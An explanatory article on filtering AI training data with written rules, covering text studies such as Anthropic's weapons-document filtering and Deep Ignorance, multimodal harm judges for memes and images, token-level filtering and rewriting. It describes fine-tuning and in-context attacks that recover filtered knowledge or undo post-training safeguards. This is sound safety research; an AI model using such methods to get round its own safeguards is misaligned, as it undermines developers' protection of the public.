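# Filtering training data by written rules: from text to images, audio, video and code

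## How does a written constitution filter a text corpus?

Constitutional filtering is a way to choose training data for an AI model. Developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that defines which content is acceptable. A judge, which is a model or other program, scores every item in a large collection against these rules, and the developers remove the items that break them before training starts. Filtering is one branch of curation, which also includes reweighting and rewriting training data.

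Researchers developed the method on text, where each item is a document. Developers also train models on images, audio, video and source code. For each of these kinds of data, or modalities, researchers need to find out whether a model acting as judge can apply the rules correctly, and whether removing what it flags makes the trained model safer. Far fewer researchers have studied the second question, because each test requires training a model. An accurate judge doesn't guarantee a safer model, and in one text experiment, adding the most accurate judge made the filter worse.

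### From corpus to trained model

A language model starts as a network with random numerical weights. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, including a lot of chemistry. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. This makes it appealing to keep unwanted knowledge out from the start.

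The developers begin with a corpus, say several hundred million web pages, and a constitution, which might forbid instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen but allow textbook microbiology. To apply the constitution, they can put it in the prompt of a general-purpose model and run the model on each document, or they can train a small classifier on examples of documents that break the rules and documents that don't. Either way, the model gives each document x a score s(x), for instance a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the document more probably breaks a rule. The developers pick a threshold t and drop every document with s(x) ≥ t. Lowering t removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. They then train a new model from scratch on the remaining documents, because an existing model has already learned from the documents they removed. To test whether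 the filter worked, they have to train a second model that is identical except that its data is unfiltered.

Most of these methods are not specific to safety. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides methods for selecting pretraining documents into hand-made rules and scoring by a model. The hand-made rules, which are things like numerical cut-offs rather than a constitution, are transparent and take little compute, but they capture only surface properties of a text. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) applies hand-made rules and then has a model score each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety. It removes any document that falls below the threshold on any one of these, and this step alone cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *TBDFiltering* (2026) includes a prompt that comes close in form to a constitution, with a page of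 written criteria that a model uses to score each web text. Its main criterion is good grammar and clear structure, whereas constitutional filtering applies criteria about other properties of the text.

### What the judge gets wrong

Suppose a corpus has one million documents and 10,000 of them break a rule, a base rate of 1%. If the judge flags 9,500 of those 10,000, its recall is 95%. If it also wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable documents, its false positive rate is 5%. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 documents it flags break a rule, so its precision is about 16%.

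Precision depends heavily on the base rate. A judge with 95% precision on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad documents would have less than 2% precision on a corpus where one document in a thousand breaks a rule. So a judge can look excellent on a balanced test set even if most of the text it removes from the corpus is harmless.

The 500 missed documents stay in the corpus, and whether they are enough to teach a model the forbidden material depends on the model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering.

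All four measures assume that someone has decided which documents break a rule, and dual-use content makes that hard. A paper on the mutations that let a flu virus spread through the air helps people design vaccines and could also help people design weapons. A more accurate judge does not solve this, because the paper has both uses, so whoever writes the constitution has to decide whether to remove it.

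### Other uses of a constitution

The word "constitution" is used in both corpus filtering and Constitutional AI, a post-training technique introduced in 2022 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In Constitutional AI, a pretrained model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against written principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model further on the rewritten answers, which changes how it responds but leaves its pretraining corpus unchanged.

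Constitutional classifiers work later still, after a model is deployed. They are separate models, trained with the help of a constitution, that screen users' messages and the deployed model's answers and block exchanges that break the rules. Such a classifier can be much the same as the judge in constitutional filtering, except that it judges conversations instead of a corpus.

Whether a constitution guides an external screen or the filtering of training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues point out that a user who runs such a model on their own machine can easily switch off an external screen. Filtering can't be switched off because it happens before training, but its mistakes are slower to correct. A company can change a classifier's rules after release, whereas a filtering mistake may come to light only at the end of a long training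 run, and fixing it may require training the model again.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus. The team had no labelled documents to test its judges on, so it generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. To produce harmful ones, the team used a version of the same model without the usual refusals to answer questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on weapons work.

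By their own count they tried six methods of detection, some of them variants of one another:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution in its prompt, in two versions with different constitutions.
- A much smaller model, fine-tuned (that is, trained further) on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- A comparison of two models' predictions. One of them, the "canary", specialises in weapons content, and a document counts as harmful if the canary finds it far more predictable than the ordinary model does.
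- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words.
- A list of suspicious names, with the score given by how densely they occur in the document.

They compared the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect judge. Sonnet with the constitution in its prompt scored best, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second, at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small model, either alone, alongside the list of names, or followed by prompted Sonnet.

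Then they pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. The small model alone did well as a filter, and adding the list of names gave no consistent improvement. When they added prompted Sonnet, the judge with the highest F1, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, and that a model learns it better from labelled examples. If that is right, it is a problem for the simplest version of constitutional filtering, which relies on the written rules alone. However, this evidence comes from one experiment with one family of judges.

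With the small model as judge and the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, which looks odd beside a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The explanation is that each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. Only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

- without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
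- with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- share remaining: 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67, a reduction of about 33%

Subtracting the score expected from guessing is fair, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Both accuracies have a margin of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41% if both errors were at their limits. The unfiltered model also scored only a little above chance. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. Neither did the natural science questions, where scores would fall first if the filter removed too much. The mathematics results were noisier.

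Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to generate the harmful documents on which they compared their judges and to measure what the trained models knew. They did read samples of what the judge had flagged in the real corpus, and these matched what they wanted to remove. That check is informative about the judge's precision, but it can't show what the judge missed.

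### Deep Ignorance

Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this the central question of *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtering targeted dual-use biology.

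The study used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms rather than a written constitution. A large language model extracted the terms from 15,231 biology papers relevant to the WMDP questions. Any document containing at least two of the terms counted as suspect. The "strong filter" removed every suspect document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in the smaller, higher-quality mixture that the models saw last. The "weak filter" sent suspect documents from the last mixture to a small trained classifier for a second check, and removed only 4.96% of that mixture. Even when the classifier was used on both parts of the data, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

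On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. About 36% of those documents were true targets, which implies a false positive rate of about 70%. The rate was this high because the test set was stacked with hard cases, such as general biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. In the main corpus of some 410 million documents, the blocklist flagged about 35 million. Nobody labelled those by hand, but a much stricter setting of the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the corpus. If that is closer to the true share of target documents, roughly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter discarded were acceptable.

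O'Brien and colleagues also distrusted the usual test, the biology part of WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, and three language models could all answer 405 of its questions without seeing the question. The team removed those 405 questions. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the answer options together. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

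| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers rated separately | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter removed about 42% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions, and the weak filter removed about half. When the answers were rated separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. The two studies used different models, judges and question sets, so these figures should not be read as a ranking. *Deep Ignorance* does show that a crude judge with a high false positive rate can still produce a model that lacks the targeted knowledge, with little measurable loss elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues concede that there may be losses that standard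 benchmarks don't measure.

The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the biology papers that the filter was meant to exclude, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, tend to fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than the best of these. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo the post-training safeguards, but the filtered models gained none of the excluded knowledge from it.

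The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to get the data. WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though they have not measured how much harder.

Filtering also does not remove a model's ability to use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues, with the help of another model, wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so a model connected to a search engine may recover much of what the filter removed. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, did stop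 models from using the supplied text. However, it and every other defence in the study failed when attackers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

### How far the text results reach

Filtering has not always worked, even for text. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found a filter ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Comparison is difficult because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. Results also differ by the kind of harm. In work by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works well for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but poorly for propensities such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can exhibit without special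 facts. This fits the evidence so far, but the conjecture was made after the results were known.

The two most encouraging findings since then use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained a model on a filtered corpus and, at intervals, also trained it to get worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

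All of these experiments removed text from the training data of text-only models. Robin Young's paper on constitutional corpus curation, which also considers a model that filters its corpus repeatedly, is limited to text as well, and Young warns that code and other modalities may need different approaches. The paper's preprint number dates from January 2025, but the current version cites work from 2026. Casper and colleagues also list extending data curation to other modalities as an open problem, and they single out hacking as a skill that filtering may not be able to separate from the defensive work it resembles.

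## What is the "document" when the data is not text?

A filter needs a unit that a judge can score and that developers can remove whole. For web text, they usually choose the page, which is rarely disputed because a page tends to have one author and one subject. The unit is less obvious for a photograph on that page, because the photograph has a caption, the caption belongs to an article, and the article may contain other photographs. Developers can cut a recording at any second, and they can divide a program into functions (named pieces of code that each do one job), divide it into files, or treat the whole repository (the folder that holds the project) as one unit.

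A smaller unit gives the judge less context. A larger one makes each removal more expensive, because acceptable material goes out with the rest. The usual candidates compare like this:

| Unit | Context the judge lacks | Good data lost with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | The caption, which may show that a picture of a wound comes from a first-aid guide | Little, though the caption now describes nothing |
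| Image with caption | The article, which may reproduce a propaganda poster in order to criticise it | A usable picture with an offensive caption, or the reverse |
| Web page with its images | Other pages on the site | All the text and pictures that broke no rule |
| Short clip | What happens before and after, such as a director stopping a staged fight | A few seconds |
| Full recording | Almost nothing that the recording itself contains | Perhaps an hour of ordinary speech for one bad minute |
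| Function | The code that calls it, and often its purpose | Little, if the program can do without it |
| Source file | The other files in the project | The harmless functions in the same file |
| Repository | Little | The whole project |

The unit that a judge scores can differ from the unit that developers remove. Developers could, for example, score small parts and remove the whole item if any part fails. This can discard many acceptable items, because one wrong flag is enough to remove an item. If the judge wrongly flags an acceptable part with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, a wholly acceptable item with n parts will be lost with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 2%, that is 33% for a page with 20 images. An hour of audio in ten-second clips has 360 parts, so even with f at 0.1% the developers would lose 30% of their acceptable recordings. In practice, mistakes tend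 to occur together (a judge that misclassifies one beach photograph will probably misclassify the next), so the true loss would be smaller, but it would still grow with the length of the item. A single score for the whole item can miss a bad part, since one bad minute may hardly change the score of an hour-long recording.

### A harmless picture with a harmless sentence

Some harm exists only in a combination, such as an image with text, so a judge that sees only one part cannot find it. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today". It is a compliment when printed over a picture of roses but an insult when printed over a photograph of a skunk, even though the sentence and the photograph are each harmless on their own.

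The real memes in the dataset Facebook released attack people for characteristics such as race or religion. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reproduces one with the word "blast" in its caption. The photograph shows a man in traditional dress, which makes "blast" refer to an explosion, a racist stereotype. The same caption is harmless over a picture of friends dancing at a party. A judge that receives only the caption has to give both memes the same score, so it either misses the racist one or flags the harmless one.

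Kiela and colleagues wanted a test that no text-only or image-only system could pass. They started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States, and annotators rebuilt suitable memes over licensed stock photographs. Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes. For each hateful meme, the team then looked for "benign confounders", minimal replacements of the picture or the text that make the meme harmless. If no new text could do this, the picture was hateful by itself. This was rare, and when one part of a meme was hateful by itself, it was almost always the text. The final dataset has 10,000 memes, which took annotators an average of 27 minutes each. On a test set in which half the memes were hateful, image-only classifiers were 52–53% accurate, barely better than guessing, and a text-only classifier was 63% accurate. The best combined model reached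 69%, compared with 85% for trained human annotators.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same difficulty. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 images with accompanying text, and annotators rated each image alone, each text alone and then the pair. When image, text and pair were all unsafe, vision-language models from 2025 or earlier classified about 90% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, such as a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly but failed to combine them correctly.

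In VLSU's ratings, a clearly unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe, but an educational question can make a disturbing picture acceptable. An image-only judge would therefore flag some acceptable pairs and miss some unsafe ones, while a text-only judge would mainly miss unsafe ones. This may not carry over fully to training data, because the texts in VLSU are questions to a chatbot, whereas a museum's caption can quote a slur for good reason. The models in the study also flagged pairs too readily when either half looked unsafe. A filter that did the same would remove much historical and educational material.

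GPT-5.5, a newer model, does better. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested it and six open models on 1,630 generated pictures with text printed on them, where any harm comes only from the combination of picture and text. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, on which guessing scores 50. GPT-5.5 scored 81 on this new set and 72 on Hateful Memes. The open models scored between 46 and 67 on the new set, where the largest scored lowest, and between 46 and 63 on Hateful Memes.

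In their explanations, the open models described the picture and the text adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained what made the pair harmful in only 52% to 76%. Given a picture of a machine with banknotes coming out of it and the words "look like a million bucks", one model described both correctly but called the pair harmless, missing the reference to counterfeiting. Saha and colleagues also swapped the picture or the text so that the right answer changed. In almost every setting, the models changed their verdict for fewer than half of these pairs, and they got both versions right for at most 35%.

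The best prompt for the judge seems to depend on the model and the dataset. Asking the open models to describe each half of a pair before considering the combination raised their scores on the new set by 17.5 points on average. The same prompt lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.4 points, and it also hurt some of the open models on Hateful Memes. Saha and colleagues attribute the gain to the models flagging fewer harmless pairs, which GPT-5.5 alone could already recognise reliably. Avoiding these false positives matters more for a filter than the F1 scores reflect, because only a small share of images on the web are harmful.

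High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't prove that a judge uses both the picture and the text. If each picture keeps the same label whatever text comes with it, a judge can label every example correctly from the picture alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to observe and one to act, which gives groups of four cases. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A judge that receives only the picture cannot distinguish the two requests, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A probe (a small classifier fitted to a model's internal representations) did so in 95.8% of them. Models may therefore hold more information about the combination than is evident from their answers, and a judge trained on those representations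 could outperform a prompted one. The test scenes are much simpler than real memes, though.

### One score for captioned images and whole pages

The usual filter for captioned images uses CLIP, a model that converts a picture and a text into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. CLIP can only compare one picture with one short text, so it cannot score a web page that has several pictures between its paragraphs. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniFilter, a model that scores both captioned images and such pages. An image encoder turns each picture into 144 tokens. These tokens go into a small language model at the picture's original place in the text, and the model outputs a single number as the score.

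To train UniFilter, Wang and colleagues took real pictures from two public collections, DataComp (captioned images) and OBELICS (web pages with images). Claude 3 Sonnet wrote captions and page texts for them at four levels of quality, scored from 0 to 3. A caption at level 0 has nothing to do with the picture, and one at level 2 gets a single detail wrong. The language model inside UniFilter has half a billion parameters, and the filter processes about 130 items per second, roughly the speed of the CLIP filter.

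From OBELICS the team kept the 15% of pages with the highest scores, each page whole. They compared this with a CLIP-based method that drops single pictures from a page if they don't resemble any of its paragraphs. They then pretrained one model on each version of the data, mixed with the same captioned images, and asked the models questions about pictures:

| Treatment of the web pages | Accuracy, no examples in the prompt | Accuracy, eight examples |
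|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 21.1% | 47.4% |
| Dropping single pictures | 25.2% | 47.4% |
| Keeping the best 15% of pages | 28.4% | 50.2% |

Selecting whole pages worked better, but the choice of unit may not be the reason, because the two methods also use different scoring models and discard different amounts of data.

UniFilter scores quality, not safety. It rates a page on whether the writing is fluent, the pictures add information and the content is educational, so a clear, well-illustrated guide to making explosives could meet all three criteria. Wang and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard, but only on the synthetic text that they used to train UniFilter. Developers could train the same architecture on safety scores instead, but they would need many labelled examples, including image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. Such labelling can be slow: the Facebook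 dataset took 27 minutes per meme.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Dropping one picture and keeping the rest of the page is partial removal. For text, Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, the smallest units of text a model processes, because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English pages that quoted French phrases. If developers removed every document containing such phrases, they would lose a lot of English text.

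Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they first had to identify the medical tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features with roughly describable meanings, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of them strongly, or if it stands next to a medical token and activates at least one. This method was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a term in medicine or computer security. It therefore processes a long passage even though the unit of removal is a fraction of a sentence.

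They tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never receives it, but this leaves holes in the text.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters after filtering 3% to 50% of all tokens from the data. For the same harm to prediction of medical text, token filtering did less harm to prediction of biology text, the neighbouring field they wanted to keep. For larger models, they report a compute slowdown, which is how many times less computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The models in the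 study span only about a 100-fold range in computation, so the larger figure seems to be extrapolated well below the smallest model. Both kinds of filtering left the model near chance on two medical exams, but token removal had a clearer advantage when the models had to write answers in their own words.

Token removal also made the model easier to control afterwards. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They attribute this to a model's ability to easily separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. If they are right, the result may not extend to toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable.

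### Rewriting and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful text but change how it is presented. Two classifiers score each text for harm from 0 to 5, and the team uses the higher score so that fewer harmful texts are missed. A language model rewrites texts scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. It turns texts scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and these are then turned into essays on why the request was wrong. The team also inserts a special warning tag at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure discards the continuations that make this tag most likely.

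They tested models of 1.7 billion parameters by counting how often harmful requests succeeded. Before the test, every model went through ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
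| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral essays added | 23.0% |

The figure for the last step is 20.0% in the paper's discussion but 23.0% in its chart. Maini and colleagues report in their published summary that the rate fell to 8.4% when the tag and the search procedure were also used.

Deletion alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model was never trained on unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. Rathi and Radford's better result with filtering fits the conjecture of O'Brien and colleagues about knowledge and propensities, since attack success measures compliance. Rewriting a text while preserving its facts would not work for developers who want a model to lack those facts.

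Rewriting can also remove facts unintentionally. One of the paper's examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child and a parent about racism, and its opening mentions neither the town nor the year. The page was part of a gallery of 13 images, but the text corpus kept only the words. In a corpus with pictures, the developers would also have to decide what to do with the photograph.

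### Blurring, muting and deleting functions

Both teams worked only with text. One can reason about counterparts for pictures, recordings and code, but the text results don't show that those counterparts would make a model safer.

Loss masking looks like the easiest operation to carry over, because it leaves the item intact. A text-to-image model learns to produce pixels, or a compressed version of them, so developers could exclude a region of the picture from what it learns to produce. A typical vision-language model only learns to produce text, so developers would have to mask the words that describe the picture instead. Masking part of a picture also requires a judge that can locate the offending region. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. They mention image segmentation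 as a source of ideas, since similar methods there outline objects from labels for whole images.

Blurring part of a picture is roughly like replacing tokens with a placeholder, but a text-to-image model also learns from the blur and may start to generate it unless the developers mask the loss there. Blurring and cropping can both break the match between image and caption. If the caption mentions a man with a knife and the crop removes the knife, the model learns a false association, or a later CLIP filter discards the pair. A crop can also remove the context that made the picture acceptable, such as the surroundings that show a poster is hanging in a museum.

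Muting a few seconds of a video leaves the speaker's lips moving without sound. The words also remain in any transcript kept in the data, so developers have to edit both. Cutting the seconds out joins two moments that were not consecutive, which is bad for a model that should learn how events unfold.

Recaptioning, in which a model writes a new caption for an existing picture, is the closest equivalent to rewriting. Some evidence suggests it could remove harm that comes from the combination of image and text. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) notes that most of the hateful memes in the Facebook dataset become benign once a plain description of the image replaces the text. But a meme's text is part of the picture, so a new caption in a separate field leaves that text in place, and an accurate captioning model may well copy it into the caption. New captions also tend to lose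 information that the pixels don't show, such as the date of a photograph and the identity of the people in it.

In code, deleting a function can stop the program from running, because other functions still call it. Developers can replace it with an empty function of the same name, and the program may then run but give wrong results. The comments and documentation would still describe what the function used to do, so a model trained on the file would learn a mismatch, as it would from a cropped picture with its old caption. An advantage of code is that developers can run the project's tests after each deletion and remove the whole file if the tests fail.

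## Can a model apply a written constitution to images?

The simplest way to apply a constitution to images is to put the rules in a vision-language model's prompt, attach an image and ask whether it breaks any rules. Developers need no labelled examples, and they can change a rule by editing a sentence. But for text, Chen and colleagues suspected that a judge model learns to recognise harm better from labelled examples than from rules in its prompt. Some image researchers try to make written rules easier to apply, while others train a judge on labelled images and keep the rules as an adjustable part of its prompt.

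Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, used a vision-language model (a type of multimodal large language model, or MLLM) to judge images against a constitution without human labels. The constitution had 14 rules about nudity, sexual poses, injuries and death. They found that plain prompting fails partly because words such as "suggestive" have no clear boundary and models mishandle rules with several conditions. Models also guess by association. For example, one reported that an animal's throat was cut based on blood on the ground. The team designed a system called CLUE to fix these problems without further training.

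### CLUE step by step

CLUE starts by making the rules objective. A language model rates each rule's objectivity from 1 to 10 and revises any rule below 9 until it reaches 9. One rule, which scored 6, forbade showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way". The revised rule forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs and scored 9. People can adjust the angle afterwards. The ratings are slightly inconsistent. The rule against showing someone in a shower or bath scored 10 in the original constitution and 9 in the revised one, although its wording didn't change.

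Checking every picture against every rule with a large model would be slow, so CLUE first uses CLIP to compare the picture with the text of each rule. It skips a rule if the similarity is 0.22 or lower. On the test images, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of the rules that the pictures broke. CLUE can't recover a violation it has skipped, but it may still flag the picture under another rule.

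A language model also splits each rule into preconditions, which it has to do only once per rule. The rule about fatal injuries becomes:

- a person or an animal is visible
- the body has visible, bloody injuries
- the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death

A picture breaks the rule only if all three of the rule's preconditions are met. In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, misjudged a picture in all ten attempts when given the complete rule, but answered correctly when asked about a single precondition.

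To check a precondition c for a picture x, CLUE asks a yes/no question and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

M(x, c) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Accepting the precondition whenever this score is above 0.5 works badly because the model's prior expectations also affect the score. InternVL2-76B, the largest model in the study, gave fatal injuries a score below 0.5 in many pictures that showed them. CLUE therefore gives the model the same question without the picture to get a baseline, M(none, c). It rejects the precondition if the score with the picture is less than 70% of the baseline, and accepts it if the picture moves the score more than 80% of the way from the baseline to 1. With a baseline of 0.2, it rejects scores below 0.14 and accepts scores above 0.84. A score of 0.3 stays undecided, whereas a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected it.

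Another comparison corrects for bias from the rest of the picture. A man's bare chest can lead a model to report bare buttocks, because the two often occur together in its training data. CLUE uses an object detector to find the object that the precondition is about, then repeats the question with that region removed. If the score drops by more than 0.6, CLUE counts the precondition as met, because the evidence was in the object itself.

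For preconditions that are still undecided, the model writes out its reasoning and then summarises the verdict in a fixed format. This is slow, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, CLUE used this step only about 1.2 times per picture.

Wang and colleagues removed some of these steps to see which ones mattered. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.7% without the preconditions and to 66.6% without the corrected probabilities. Recall fell by less than one point when they removed only the comparison with the image that had the object cut out.

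### Does it beat plain prompting?

The team could not find a public dataset labeled by objective rules, so they made one with a text-to-image model. It has about 700 pictures that break a rule and 700 that come close to breaking one, such as a medical model of a skeleton for the rule about internal organs.

The paper compares methods mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge with 98% precision and 37% recall has an ordinary average of about 0.67 but an F1 of only 0.53. F1 doesn't count the acceptable pictures that the judge correctly lets through, so it is a poor guide to how much good data a filter would remove. The false positive rate measures this, and although the paper doesn't list it, it can be calculated from accuracy and recall. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures,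 accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe pictures that pass. CLUE with InternVL2-76B had 95.9% recall and 94.8% accuracy, so 2 × 94.8 − 95.9 = 93.7% of safe pictures passed and 6.3% did not.

| Model | Method | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Whole constitution in the prompt | 36.7% | 0.7% | 0.534 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLUE | 88.9% | 16.3% | 0.866 |
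| InternVL2-8B | Whole constitution in the prompt | 32.3% | 0.5% | 0.487 |
| InternVL2-8B | CLUE | 91.2% | 16.4% | 0.879 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Whole constitution in the prompt | 80.0% | 46.8% | 0.705 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | CLUE | 93.6% | 21.2% | 0.871 |
| InternVL2-76B | Whole constitution in the prompt | 79.7% | 8.7% | 0.846 |
| InternVL2-76B | CLUE | 95.9% | 6.3% | 0.949 |

CLUE raised F1 for every model, and the 8-billion-parameter model with CLUE beat the 76-billion-parameter model without it. Asking the largest model to think step by step about the whole constitution lowered its F1 to 0.809. The two smallest models had higher recall with CLUE but also many more false positives.

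The gain also depends on the rule. With plain prompting, InternVL2-76B classified every test picture about internal organs and fatal injuries correctly, and it did better than CLUE on decaying bodies (95.0% against 87.5%). It was also perfect on fatal injuries when the prompt contained no rules and only asked whether the picture was fit for public viewing. CLUE helped most with rules that are hard to guess, raising accuracy from 54.4% to 96.7% for kissing with teeth visible and from 66% to 91% for kneeling with an open mouth. Each rule has only 80 to 120 pictures, so small differences mean little, but these two gains are large. Plain prompting seems to work when a rule agrees with what the model has already learned to treat as unsafe, and often to fail when it doesn't.

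### What a measurable rule leaves out

Rewriting a rule can make it easier to apply while changing what it forbids. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on the rule about legs rose from 74% to 98% when "an angle exceeding 90 degrees" replaced "suggestive". They generated 50 violating and 50 borderline pictures for each rule, so the two wordings seem to have been tested on different pictures. If so, the 98% means that the judge can recognise pictures generated to match the new rule, not that it has become better at finding suggestive ones.

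The borderline pictures for this rule were not very close to the border either, since a judge could pass all of them without estimating an angle. Their prompts describe a person standing by a lake in swimming trunks, someone in exercise clothes sitting on a mat, and someone in shorts sitting cross-legged at a park.

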